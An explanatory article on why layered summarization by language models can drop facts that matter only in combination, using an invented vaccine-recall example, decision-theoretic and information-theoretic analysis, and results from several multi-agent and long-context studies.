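# Evidence that is decisive only in combination, and how layered summarization loses it

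## What is layered summarization, and when is evidence jointly decisive?

Layered summarization is a way of reviewing a text, or a collection of texts, that is too long for one reader. Someone splits the material into chunks, and a separate reader summarizes each one. Other readers then summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one final summary or answer remains. Offices have long worked this way. For example, case officers write up files, a section head condenses the write-ups, and a minister gets one page. Many of the readers are now language models.

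Layered summarization is prone to losing jointly decisive evidence, which is a set of facts that change the right decision only when taken together. When the facts lie in different chunks, each reaches a reader who has no reason to think it matters and can reasonably leave it out. The person or model at the top then gets the answer wrong, even though every summary is accurate.

### Reasons for splitting a text

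A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the window of many leading models at roughly 256,000 tokens or more, and 16,000 to 50,000 tokens are enough for an elaborate literary work. A novel therefore fits, but ten years of hospital incident reports or a large company's email may not.

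Besides having limited room, models get worse at using a text as it gets longer. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to perfect at finding a fact stated in the input. They did far worse when they had to follow a long series of changes, such as orders arriving in a market, and on three tasks of that kind they were often no better than a naive baseline. The researchers told the models not to rely on code, so the scores probably understate what a model with tools could do.

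Splitting a long input into shorter pieces can help. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran models of the GPT-4o generation on six tasks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. On five of the six, splitting the input matched or beat the strongest model reading everything at once. The exception was naming a masked character from dialogue spread through a whole script. Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting must do better past some length if the loss from reading everything at once grows faster than linearly with length and the loss from splitting grows only linearly. The argument is valid, but it assumes that each chunk adds no more than a fixed amount of error, which is doubtful when an answer depends on facts in three different chunks.

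A smaller window can also hurt performance. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared 200,000-token and million-token windows for Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though AI agents of this kind can keep notes in files and use compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier working history with a summary.

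### From chunks to an answer

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A program cuts the document into chunks of fixed length (8,000 tokens in the paper's experiments, on court files and books that averaged more than 130,000 tokens). A model summarizes each chunk. The program then joins consecutive summaries until they reach a set length, and a model summarizes the combined text. The merging repeats until one summary is left. If the review has a question to answer, the last step produces the answer.

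In layered summarization, a lower-layer summarizer reads one chunk of the source text and selects what to pass upward. An aggregator then combines the summaries, without access to the source text unless someone provides some of it.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built an early version of layered summarization. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels with a context window of only 2,048 tokens. They divided an average book into about 200 chunks of some 600 tokens each. Each summary on the next layer combined ten to thirteen chunk summaries, giving about 20 summaries, and usually two more layers followed. The final summary was at most 384 tokens long, or about one token for every 300 in the book. The input for each summary also included as many earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit, but nothing from later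 in the book.

OpenAI summarized books in layers mainly to let people supervise work they had no time to check themselves, rather than to get around the limit on how much text a model can read at once. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already described recursive reward modeling, in which people train an assistant on easier tasks and then use it to help them judge harder ones. Books were a good test because a labeler, paid by OpenAI to write and rate summaries, needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single step of the layered task. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains that layers let a person judge a summary by reading summaries of smaller parts instead of the book.

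This saving puts jointly decisive evidence at risk. Labelers rated each summary only against the model's immediate input, which above the first layer consisted of other summaries. Their guidelines instructed them to penalize unnecessary small details. In training, the reward for a summary never depended on how useful it was in higher layers. A model that kept a dull detail from chapter 2 because chapter 30 might need it would probably have received a lower rating, with no later reward if the detail proved useful. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting labelers consult the book itself, but decided against it because of the short context windows and the extra complexity.

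Labelers who had read the whole book gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of six out of seven. On average, the summaries scored well below human-written ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the method itself might limit quality, because an early detail in a mystery novel may turn out to matter only at the end, and a growing resentment may show only in details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. *BooookScore* (2023), a later study of book summaries, found that omissions were the most common coherence error. It counted gaps that are visible in the summary, such as an event that appears without a key detail, so it would not count a fact that was missing entirely and left no such gap.

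### General summaries and summaries for a question

A summarizer can judge what is relevant to a question only if it has the question, and many summarizers don't. A typical prompt for summarizing fiction, in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), tells the model to "keep the most important plot information". That is sensible if nobody yet knows what readers will ask, but a summary written for a general reader may leave out what someone with a particular question needs.

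The alternative is to give every summarizer the question in advance. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), a model first marks the passages relevant to the question, labels each with its source block, and then summarizes them with reference to the question.

In a small trial, Wu and colleagues reran their whole procedure with the question inserted at every step. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the resulting top-level summaries, compared with 10 of 100 from the general ones. They graded their own work, and many of the texts appeared to be the wrong book for their questions, but these problems are unlikely to explain a threefold gap. However, each new question requires another pass through the entire book.

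A summarizer that has the question may still not know what to pass upward. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each summarizer returns only the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the right one may never reach the aggregator, so each has to return its two smallest. Xu and colleagues had a planning model rewrite the instruction this way before the summarizers started. The planning model could do this because the question alone was enough to work out which numbers might matter, which is often not the case for questions about documents.

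### An invented example

The following case is invented. A hospital reviews 300 reports to find out whether it must recall any vaccine batch. It splits them into 30 chunks of ten, and every lower-layer summarizer has the question. Three of the reports matter:

- Report 12, in chunk 2: batch 41 was in freezer 3 throughout March.
- Report 140, in chunk 14: freezer 3 lost power for nine hours on 12 March, and staff closed the matter.
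- Report 266, in chunk 27, a product sheet: the vaccine spoils after six hours without power.

Anyone who reads the three together can tell that Batch 41 went nine hours without power, three hours longer than it can tolerate, and that the hospital must recall it. Researchers often use a reader like this, who has all the relevant facts, as a standard of comparison called the full-information reader.

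Read separately, none of the three reports looks important. Every batch is in some freezer, so report 12 is a stock record like dozens of others, and nothing in chunk 2 indicates that freezer 3 is special. Report 140 is about equipment. The freezer might have held blood plasma, or nothing, and staff had closed the matter, which suggests that someone had already dealt with the consequences. Report 266 describes a product but no event. A competent summarizer with only a few lines for ten reports could reasonably drop any of these. In decision theory, a fact's value of information is how much it raises the expected payoff of a decision, and each of these facts has almost none by itself.

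No two of the reports settle the question. Reports 12 and 140 together show that batch 41 was in a freezer without power, which is worrying, but some products survive that. Reports 140 and 266 don't establish whether freezer 3 held any of the vaccine. Reports 12 and 266 give no sign that anything went wrong.

Suppose the summaries accurately report routine stock records in chunk 2, equipment faults that staff resolved in chunk 14, product documents in chunk 27, and no mention of a recall in any of the 30 chunks. Now imagine a second hospital whose archive differs only by one digit in chunk 2, because its batch 41 was in freezer 4, which never lost power. All 30 summaries would be the same, so the aggregator would have no basis for giving the two hospitals different answers, yet the first must recall the batch and the second must not. Even a more capable aggregator could only guess, or give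 both hospitals the same warning that it cannot rule out a recall.

A careful summarizer might well keep report 140, since a nine-hour outage is unusual. The aggregator would then have evidence of a possible problem, but it still could not determine what was in the freezer.

### Other failures that look similar

Layered reviews also fail in ways that need different remedies. If the summary of chunk 14 put the outage at nine minutes, anyone who compared it with the chunk could catch the error. The GPT-3 summarizer made an error like this with *Pride and Prejudice*, turning a request for a dance into a marriage proposal because the passage mentioned only asking for a hand. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify such invented content. In the freezer case, a checker making the same comparison would find nothing false. They would probably find no serious gap either, because a checker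 who judges completeness one item at a time sees no more than the summarizer saw. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had raters judge completeness this way in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

Or suppose that report 77 mentions, in a single line, that the manufacturer has withdrawn batch 58. The line is rare and easy to miss, but it answers the question by itself, so a summarizer who drops it has clearly made a mistake. An instruction to pass on every mention of a withdrawal would do much to prevent this. Tests that hide one fact in a long text measure roughly this skill. Yen and colleagues report near-perfect scores on such tests at 512,000 tokens, but those scores are not evidence that a model would keep report 12.

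An aggregator can also receive all three facts and fail to combine them. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes this from two failures lower in the hierarchy: a message format that cannot carry the needed information, and a sender that does not pick out the relevant evidence. In one experiment, a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries and the code to look up, and answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When allowed eight times as much reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. The freezer case is a failure to pick out the evidence, so extra reasoning by the aggregator doesn't help, because it lacks the evidence it needs.

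Xu and colleagues do a similar accounting with a formula. They write the share of the ideal score that a layered system keeps as a product of three ratios:

share kept = task ratio × aggregator ratio × summarizer ratio

The task ratio is the best score any available aggregator could reach from the best possible chunk outputs, divided by the ideal score. The aggregator ratio is the actual aggregator's score divided by the best available aggregator's score on the same outputs. The summarizer ratio is the score from the actual chunk outputs divided by the score from the best possible ones. The three ratios multiply, so if each is 0.9, the system achieves about 73% of the ideal score.

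In the freezer case, whether the loss belongs to the summarizers or to the task depends on what "best possible" means. If it means best in hindsight, the task ratio is 1, because one short line in each of three summaries would have been enough. The whole loss then belongs to the summarizers, even though they misread nothing and followed their instructions. If it means the best that a reader of one chunk could choose, the loss belongs to the task, and better summarizers would not remove it.

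## How can facts be worthless apart and decisive together?

The value of information, which is how much a fact raises the expected payoff of a decision, can be written as a difference:

value of information = best expected payoff with the signal − best expected payoff without it

A signal is a piece of information considered before anyone knows what it will say, such as the type of part named on an order form. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, write the first term as

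V(A) = E[ max over d of E[ u(d, e) | A = a ] ]

The value of information from a signal A is how much seeing the signal raises the expected payoff u of the best decision. With the signal, a person can choose the decision d with the highest expected payoff for each reading a, given what that reading implies about the true state e. The average of these payoffs over all readings can't be lower than the best expected payoff without the signal, because the person can ignore it. The value is zero if the same decision is best for every reading.

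Facts that are worthless alone can be decisive together in at least three ways. They can match each other, add up as weak evidence, or form a chain.

### Matching facts

A clerk must accept or reject a delivery. The part ordered and the part delivered are each type X or type Y with equal probability, independently of each other. The clerk should accept if the types match and reject if they differ. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

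With no information, the clerk is right half the time, so the expected payoff is 0.5. If the clerk reads only the order form and learns that the order was for type X, the delivered part is still equally likely to be X or Y. The expected payoff stays at 0.5, so the order form adds 0. The delivery note alone adds 0 for the same reason. A clerk with both documents is always right and gets 1, so together the documents add 0.5.

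Each of these documents, on its own, carries no information about the answer. Someone who has only the order form puts the chance of a mismatch at 50%, whatever the form says. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) uses the same structure, known as XOR ("exclusive or"), for two experts who each see one random bit and must forecast whether the bits differ. Both always forecast 50%. No method of combining the experts' forecasts has a useful guarantee without some restriction on how their information fits together.

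The result doesn't depend on the odd assumption that half of all deliveries are wrong. If the supplier sends the right type 95% of the time, whichever type the customer ordered, accepting every delivery scores 0.95 on average. Reading both documents then adds 0.05, and reading either one alone still adds 0.

One document can be useful on its own when one type is much more common than the other. Suppose nine in ten orders and nine in ten deliveries are for type X, again independently. An order for type Y is then a warning of a mismatch, because the delivery is probably type X, and the order form alone adds 0.08. The two documents together add 0.18, which is more than the sum of their separate values. So a matching fact has some value on its own if one of its possible readings is enough to change the decision, as an order for type Y is here.

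### Cumulative weak evidence

An auditor must decide whether to open a fraud investigation. The prior probability of fraud is 1%. Investigating is worth 1 if there is fraud and -1 if there isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the auditor should investigate only if the probability of fraud is above 50%.

The files contain eight facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, which means that it is twice as probable if there is fraud as if there is none. They are also conditionally independent: once the auditor knows whether there is fraud, one fact says nothing further about another. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each fact, so after n facts

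probability of fraud = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99)

The probability is about 2% with one fact, 39% with six, 56% with seven and 72% with all eight. One fact alone, or even six together, leaves the probability below 50% and so has a value of exactly zero. With all eight, the expected payoff from investigating is 0.44.

Unlike the order form, each of these facts is informative on its own. An auditor who sees only one should raise their estimate from 1% to 2% and could tell a colleague about that small change, whereas a clerk who has only the order form has no change to report.

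The arithmetic also depends on the facts being conditionally independent. If all eight trace back to one former employee's story, the first may double the odds and the other seven add almost nothing, which leaves the probability near 2%. An aggregator who receives eight suspicious facts without their sources can't tell whether the probability is 2% or 72%.

### Chained facts

The freezer reports are chained facts, because each makes another relevant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hospital has ten freezers and batch 41 is equally likely to be in any of them. Each freezer has a 1% chance of a nine-hour outage, and one vaccine in three spoils within nine hours.

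| What the reader knows | Probability that batch 41 spoiled |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| Batch 41 was in freezer 3 | 0.3% |
| Freezer 3 lost power for nine hours | 3.6% |
| The vaccine spoils within nine hours | 1% |
| Location and spoilage time | 1% |
| Outage and spoilage time | 11% |
| Location and outage | 33% |
| All three | 100% |

If the hospital recalls a batch only when the probability is above 50%, no single fact or pair of facts justifies a recall. The outage alone stands out because it multiplies the probability by about eleven. The batch's location alone doesn't change the probability, but it raises it from 11% to certainty for someone who already knows the other two facts.

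*When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) gives a simpler chain, in which one signal is a forecast of tomorrow's weather and the other is the forecaster's qualification. The qualification only indicates how far to trust the forecast, so without the forecast it is useless for predicting the weather.

Courts deal with chained facts too, and lawyers call the idea conditional relevance. For example, a spoken warning helps to prove that someone knew of a danger only if that person heard it. Under Rule 104(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may admit such evidence on the condition that proof of the missing fact comes later. This works because the lawyer who offers the evidence knows both facts and can explain how they connect, which nobody does in a layered review.

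### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two goods complements if each is worth more to someone who has the other, and substitutes if it is worth less. Börgers and his co-authors apply the terms to information. Two signals are complements if

V(both) − V(second alone) ≥ V(first alone) − V(neither)

and substitutes if the inequality runs the other way. An encrypted message and its key are complements. Two advisers who work from the same sources and always agree are substitutes, because the second adds nothing to the first.

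Börgers and colleagues' definition requires the inequality to hold in every decision problem. In a simple setting with two states of the world and two possible readings for each signal, where each signal is informative by itself, they show that the signals are complements exactly when some pair of readings shows "meaning reversal", which means that each reading alone makes a state more probable, but the two together make it less probable or leave its probability unchanged.

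In an example from earlier work in finance, one analyst learns whether a company's lead engineer is leaving to found a competitor, and another learns whether the engineer's technology is likely to succeed. A promising technology is good news for the company if the engineer stays and bad news if the engineer leaves. The reverse is true of a failing technology, because the company is better off without the project. Neither analyst can tell whether their own finding is good or bad news without knowing the other's.

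Many pairs of signals are neither complements nor substitutes by this standard, including pairs of weak signals whose evidence accumulates. Two conditionally independent signs of fraud point to fraud more strongly together than apart, so there is no reversal. An auditor willing to act at a 1.5% probability of fraud would act on either sign alone.

Even the forecaster's qualification fails the test if it carries any information about the weather. The qualification alone could then sway someone who was almost undecided, while a very strong forecast could settle the matter whatever the qualification was.

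Chen and Waggoner instead define complements and substitutes relative to a given decision. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses) are complements for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and it takes both readings to know whether they are. They are substitutes for someone deciding how warmly to dress, because either gives a fair idea of how the air will feel. The share prices of two technology companies may be substitutes for an investor considering a fund that tracks the whole sector, and complements for one choosing between the two companies.

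This second definition suits layered summarization better, because a review usually serves a particular decision. It also strengthens the case for giving summarizers the question. Facts that are redundant for one question may be jointly decisive for another, so a summarizer without the question can't tell which ones are safe to drop. Chen and Waggoner prove that, if the definition also covers partial versions of each signal, signals are substitutes for every purpose only in the trivial case where any one of them reveals everything the whole set would, so nobody can avoid the problem by collecting such facts.

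Partial versions matter because one report can contain both kinds of information. Suppose two reports share a routine finding, and each also contains one half of a matching pair. A correct answer is worth 1.2 on the routine question and 1 on the matching question. Either report alone adds 0.6, and the other then adds only 0.5, so the reports look like substitutes. A summarizer who keeps the shared finding and drops the rest of the second report as minor detail will lose the information needed to answer the matching question.

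### Synergy and the dispute over measuring it

Information theory describes the same problem without reference to a decision. Its basic measure, mutual information, is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount needed to settle a fair coin toss. In the clerk's case, the order form and the delivery note each carry 0 bits about whether the types match, but together they carry 1 bit.

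Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting such totals into parts, an approach called partial information decomposition. With two sources there are four parts: redundant information, which either source provides; the unique information of each source; and synergy, which only the combination provides. They fit together like this:

- information from source 1 = redundancy + unique 1
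- information from source 2 = redundancy + unique 2
- information from both = redundancy + unique 1 + unique 2 + synergy

Mutual information gives the left-hand sides of the three equations, but there are four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives only synergy minus redundancy, so large amounts of each can cancel out. Finding all four parts requires an independent definition of one of them, and researchers disagree about how to define it. The clerk's case doesn't depend on that choice. Each source alone provides 0 bits, so if none of the parts can be negative, the redundant and unique information must be zero and the whole bit must be synergy.

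Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each possible outcome, averaged over outcomes. This measure is misleading for two independent coin tosses when the question is how both coins landed. Each toss gives 1 bit about every outcome, so the measured redundancy is 1 bit, even though the tosses concern different coins. By the equations above, the synergy must then also be 1 bit, so a reviewer who relied on this score would find "synergy" between two unrelated facts.

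Later definitions fix this problem but create another. In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues studied measures motivated by decision theory, under which two independent coins share nothing. They proved that no such scheme extends to three sources without negative amounts. Suppose the sources are two coin tosses and a record of whether they differ, and the question is what all three are. Any two items determine the third, so the total is only 2 bits. No two items share anything, but each shares a full bit with the other two taken together. These are three separate bits, so some other part must be −1 or lower for the total to be 2.

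A more recent proof makes a universally accepted measure look unlikely. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that three ordinary properties of information cannot all hold after the split. These are that amounts are never negative, that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the amounts, and that information about a two-part answer equals information about the first part plus information about the second part given the first (the chain rule). *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on the best.

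Synergy identifies matching facts well, but evidence can be jointly decisive without it, and a better measure wouldn't solve that problem for layered summarization. When facts are conditionally independent, the information they carry separately adds up to at least as much as they carry together, so redundancy is at least as large as synergy. The eight signs of fraud would therefore count, on balance, as redundant, although the auditor needs at least seven of them to act.

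### Choosing facts one at a time

A summarizer with room for only a few facts tends to rate them one by one and keep the best. Whether this works depends on whether the facts are substitutes or complements.

Chen and Waggoner study the general problem of choosing at most k signals before making a decision. A simple method, greedy selection, repeatedly takes whichever signal adds most to those already chosen, until it has k. If the signals are substitutes, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gain from the best possible choice.

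The gap is the difference in value between the current selection and the best set of k signals. Adding the whole best set would close the gap. Substitutes lose value as others accumulate, so the gains from adding each member of the best set separately must sum to at least the gap, and at least one member must close 1/k of it or more. Adding the signal with the largest gain at each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ remains, which is always below 1/e. With three signals, at most 8/27 of the possible gain is missing.

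Greedy selection depends on what has already been selected. A lower-layer summarizer has no access to what was kept from other chunks and can only rank facts by their separate value, so the final set may repeat the same information. The loss is still limited when the facts are substitutes, because the best set of k facts is then worth at most k times the best single fact. Ranking by separate value always selects that fact, so the result is worth at least 1/k of the best possible.

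Greedy selection has no such guaranteed minimum when documents are complements. Suppose the clerk may keep two documents out of 100, and one of the others, say a note on the supplier's general record, adds 0.01 by itself. Greedy selection takes that note first. The order form, the delivery note and every other document would then each add 0, so the second choice is arbitrary. The clerk ends up with a gain of 0.01 when 0.5 was available. If the supplier's record were less informative, the share achieved would be even smaller, and it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

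Testing combinations instead of single facts would solve this, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Among 100 documents there are 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten. In their proof, Chen and Waggoner make one set of k signals valuable and every other set of that size or smaller worthless, so only testing the right set reveals it. They conclude that no method can guarantee any positive share of the best result for complements without an exponential number of tests.

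That conclusion applies to a chooser who can learn about signals only by asking what a given set would be worth. Readers can also look for links between documents. An order form and a delivery note usually carry the same order number, and anyone who notices it can pair them without testing thousands of combinations. The proof rules out relying on value scores alone, but not methods that use the documents' contents.

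Selecting facts one at a time can work even on a chain if the reader has all the documents and ranks facts by how much they change the probability, rather than by whether they change the decision. In the freezer case, this reader would pick the outage first, because it raises the probability from 0.3% to 3.6%, then the location, which now raises it to 33%, and finally the spoilage time, which completes the chain. Splitting the reports into chunks breaks this sequence, because the person with the storage record never learns of the outage that would make the record important. With the order form and the delivery note, even a reader who had everything would have no fact to pick first, since neither document changes the probability on its own.

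## Can a summarizer that sees one chunk know what to keep?

A summary is a message of limited length about a chunk, written for a reader that hasn't seen it. If the summarizer has exact information about how the aggregator will combine its chunk with the others, it can sometimes send a few characters without losing anything the aggregator needs. Without that information, it may have to send almost the whole chunk to be safe.

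### Sending a probability instead of the facts

A reader can send a very short message by passing on its own conclusion instead of the facts. One such message is a local probability report, which gives the reader's estimate of the answer from its own part alone, such as "2% chance of fraud". Chu and Shen worked out how much information these reports lose even when every reader calculates perfectly.

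They score forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the true answer a probability of 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores log 2, or about 0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores about 4.6. These scores are in nats, and log 2 nats equal one bit. The lowest average log loss anyone can reach with some information is called the conditional entropy, H, of the answer given that information.

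Let Y be the answer, S what everyone knows, U all the readers' private facts, and P the list of exact local probabilities. Then

reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

The first term is the best possible score with only the reports, and the second is the best possible score with the facts. Anyone with the facts could work out the reports, so adding the reports, P, to the second term changes nothing. The difference therefore equals I(Y; U | S, P), the information about the answer that the facts add to the reports.

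For conditionally independent facts, the reporting loss is zero. Take the auditor's eight signs of fraud, and put each in a different chunk. Each sign doubles the prior odds of 1 to 99, so each reader reports odds of 2 to 99, or about 2%. The average of eight such reports is also 2%, but the aggregator can do better than average them:

joint odds = product of the reported odds ÷ (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

With eight reports, the combined odds of fraud are (2/99)⁸ ÷ (1/99)⁷ = 256/99, or a probability of 72%, exactly what a reader with all eight facts would get. Each report already includes the prior, so without the division the aggregator would count the low prior eight times and put the probability of fraud near zero.

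This method works only if the figures are exact and the facts are conditionally independent. A reader that writes "no sign of fraud" because 2% seems negligible omits the only evidence it had.

Chu and Shen tested the formula on a machine that might be faulty. Three agents each had a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection result. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, reported probabilities, and a program combined them. The formula gave the exact joint probability for all 32 combinations of readings, with an average log loss of 0.440. Averaging the reports scored 0.514. Multiplying the odds without the correction, which counts the shared inspection three times, scored 0.560.

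For two matching facts, the reporting loss is as large as it can be. In the clerk's case, both reports are always 50%, so someone with only the reports can't get a loss below log 2. Someone with the documents has a loss of 0, so the reporting loss is log 2.

To test this, Chu and Shen gave one agent an order's requirements and another a product's specifications. Each listed a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, along with an irrelevant folder colour and batch tag. The product was compatible if the connectors matched and both ratings met the requirements. On 60 test cases, the pooled probabilities gave 44 correct answers (73%), while a model that received the specifications themselves got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their local probabilities exactly, so the loss came from passing on probabilities instead of specifications. The pooled probabilities did little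 better than always answering "incompatible" would. If a rating meets a requirement whenever it is at least as high, only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so that answer would be right 72% of the time.

A further experiment varied the size of the loss. Two agents each had a noisy sensor reading and half of a code, and the halves gave an extra clue only when combined. Across nine settings, the formula predicted losses from 0 to 0.693 nats, and the larger Qwen model's measured penalty for using probabilities instead of facts was always within 0.020 nats of the prediction. A model that estimated and read perfectly would have to match the formula, so the experiment tested whether the larger model was close enough to perfect to do the same. The smaller model was not close enough. In three settings that were equally hard for a perfect reader, the predicted loss fell from 0.393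 to 0.074, but the smaller model's measured penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375, even with its invalid answers excluded. It made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in using the complete facts.

Probabilities can carry more information if the readers exchange them repeatedly. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents who hold alternate bits of a sequence and take turns stating a probability. Each new bit shifts the probability by a distinctive amount that depends on the earlier bits, so the next speaker can work out from the last number what the earlier bits imply, and then add its own bit. If the agents exchange only the action they favour, their messages convey nothing about the bits after the first, and in a three-bit example their decision differs from the best one a quarter of the time. Exchanging probabilities repeatedly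 wouldn't help the clerk, because the first document doesn't shift the probability at all.

The exchange also depends on accurate probabilities, which language models often don't give. Shi and colleagues had pairs of GPT models solve mazes when each model could see only half the map. For three of the four models, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. Correcting the probabilities with a small trained network at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, but for one model, most of the gain came from ruling out two directions that were rarely correct.

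### Looking up one entry

If probabilities lose too much information, a summarizer can send facts instead, but it has to choose which ones. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how many bits people with different information must exchange to work out an answer. In one of its standard problems, a lookup, a reader has a table of K yes-or-no entries and the aggregator needs one of them, but the reader doesn't know which.

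To guarantee the right answer, the reader must send K bits, as many as the table contains. With fewer than K bits, there are fewer possible messages than the 2ᴷ possible tables, so two different tables must produce the same message. If the aggregator needs an entry where those tables differ, it will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. The two hospitals with batch 41 in different freezers are an example.

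Allowing a few wrong answers barely shortens the message. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) proves that the message needs at least K × (1 − H(e)) bits, where K is the number of table entries, e is the chance of a wrong answer, and H(e) is the entropy of an event with that chance. For 1,024 entries and a 1% error rate, the minimum is about 941 bits.

If the aggregator asks first, however, it can name one of K entries in about log₂ K bits, and the reader replies with one bit. For 1,024 entries, the whole exchange takes 11 bits.

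Chu and Shen tested the lookup with a maintenance manual. One agent had the manual, which listed 16 or 64 error codes and whether each meant the machine needed service. Another agent knew which code had come up. Their messages could use at most 64 tokens in total. When rows had to be sent without knowledge of the code, a program sent the first seven, and the final reader answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. The right row was among the seven in only 29 cases, so many of the correct answers were guesses. When the other agent named the code first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. They also answered all 100 correctly without an exchange if everyone knew the code from the start, so the advantage came from knowing what to look for.

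The models were worse than the program at choosing which rows to send blind. When told to send at most five rows, the smaller Qwen model sent 2.8 on average and the larger one sent 4.9. The right row reached the reader in 10 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

A more compact message can remove the advantage of asking. In another version, the program wrote the entries in an agreed order as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries. A 64-row manual then took about 30 tokens instead of 460, and the reader answered all 50 test cases at the two smaller sizes correctly without a question. With 1,024 rows, the compact table no longer fitted into 64 tokens, and the score fell to 18 out of 25, against 25 with a question. At 256 tokens the whole table fitted, but the reader still made three mistakes until it had more room to reason.

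Asking first also has drawbacks. On the largest manuals, it reduced the delivered text from about 244 tokens to 28, but the total number of tokens processed rose to about eight times as many because three models had to run instead of one. It also depends on the model sending the question. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model from Google, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 correct answers when asking first, compared with 37 using the blind method.

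These tasks were artificial, and the models were small. Larger models would probably estimate more accurately and forget fewer questions. But in other ways the tasks were easier than reviewing documents. Chu and Shen told every agent the rules that generated the cases. They also numbered the facts, and a program copied the chosen ones exactly. A summarizer of hospital reports has no numbered list to choose from, and nobody has told it that another reader has the matching code.

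The review's question, "Must the hospital recall any batch?", doesn't mention freezer 3, so giving it to every summarizer doesn't identify the freezer's contents as something to keep. A more useful question is "What was in freezer 3 in March?", but the aggregator can generate it only once its input includes the outage. By then the summarizer of chunk 2 has finished, so the question helps only if the system can return to the original text.

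### When a few bits are enough

A message can be short even if the answer depends on every fact in the chunk. Suppose the aggregator has to determine whether the total number of faults in two chunks is odd or even. Each reader needs to report only whether its own count is odd or even, which takes one bit.

Checking whether two long documents are identical takes almost as little communication. The readers treat their documents as strings of ones and zeros and agree in advance on a random selection of positions, where each position has an even chance of being included. Each reader counts the ones at those positions and reports whether the count is odd or even. Identical documents always give the same result, and different documents give different results half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh selections, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million. The 20 reported bits act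 as a fingerprint of the document, and 20 are enough however long the document is.

Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues analyze this problem in *Quantum fingerprinting*, with two senders and a referee who sees only their messages, the same arrangement as two summarizers and an aggregator. If the senders share a short random key, the length of the fingerprint depends on the acceptable error rate and not on the length of the documents. Without a shared key, the fingerprint must grow with the square root of the document's length, which is still far less than a lookup requires.

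The clerk's problem becomes easy in the same way if both readers know that someone will compare the part ordered with the part delivered. Each can then report the part type in one word. Each fact is still worthless by itself, but the reader has a reason to keep it. However, fingerprints can only test for an exact match. A fingerprint of "batch 41" won't match one of "batch no. 41", and a fingerprint of "nine hours" can't show that nine is more than six.

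Knowing the relation doesn't always make the message short. Suppose two readers each have a list and the aggregator must determine whether any item appears on both. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, proves that a one-way message about one list may need a number of bits proportional to the number of possible items, even if some errors are allowed. This is because the problem includes the case where one list contains a single item, and checking for an overlap then means looking that item up in the other list. The hospital faces a version of this problem when one reader has the list of freezers that failed and another has the list of freezers that held vaccine.

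### Why ordinary text may be easier

These bounds can make summarizing sound harder than it is. *Unit Interval Selection in Random Order Streams* (2026) notes that the lookup bound holds on average over random tables, not just for a few contrived ones. But that average treats every entry as a coin toss and every question as equally likely. Most text is more predictable, and so are the questions people ask about it.

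If 3 of 1,000 freezers lost power, a reader can list those three in about 28 bits instead of using 1,000 bits to give the status of every freezer. *Communication Complexity of Permutation-Invariant Functions* (2015) gives a lower bound for such tables that is proportional to the number of yes entries or the number of no entries, whichever is smaller, so the bound falls as exceptions become rarer.

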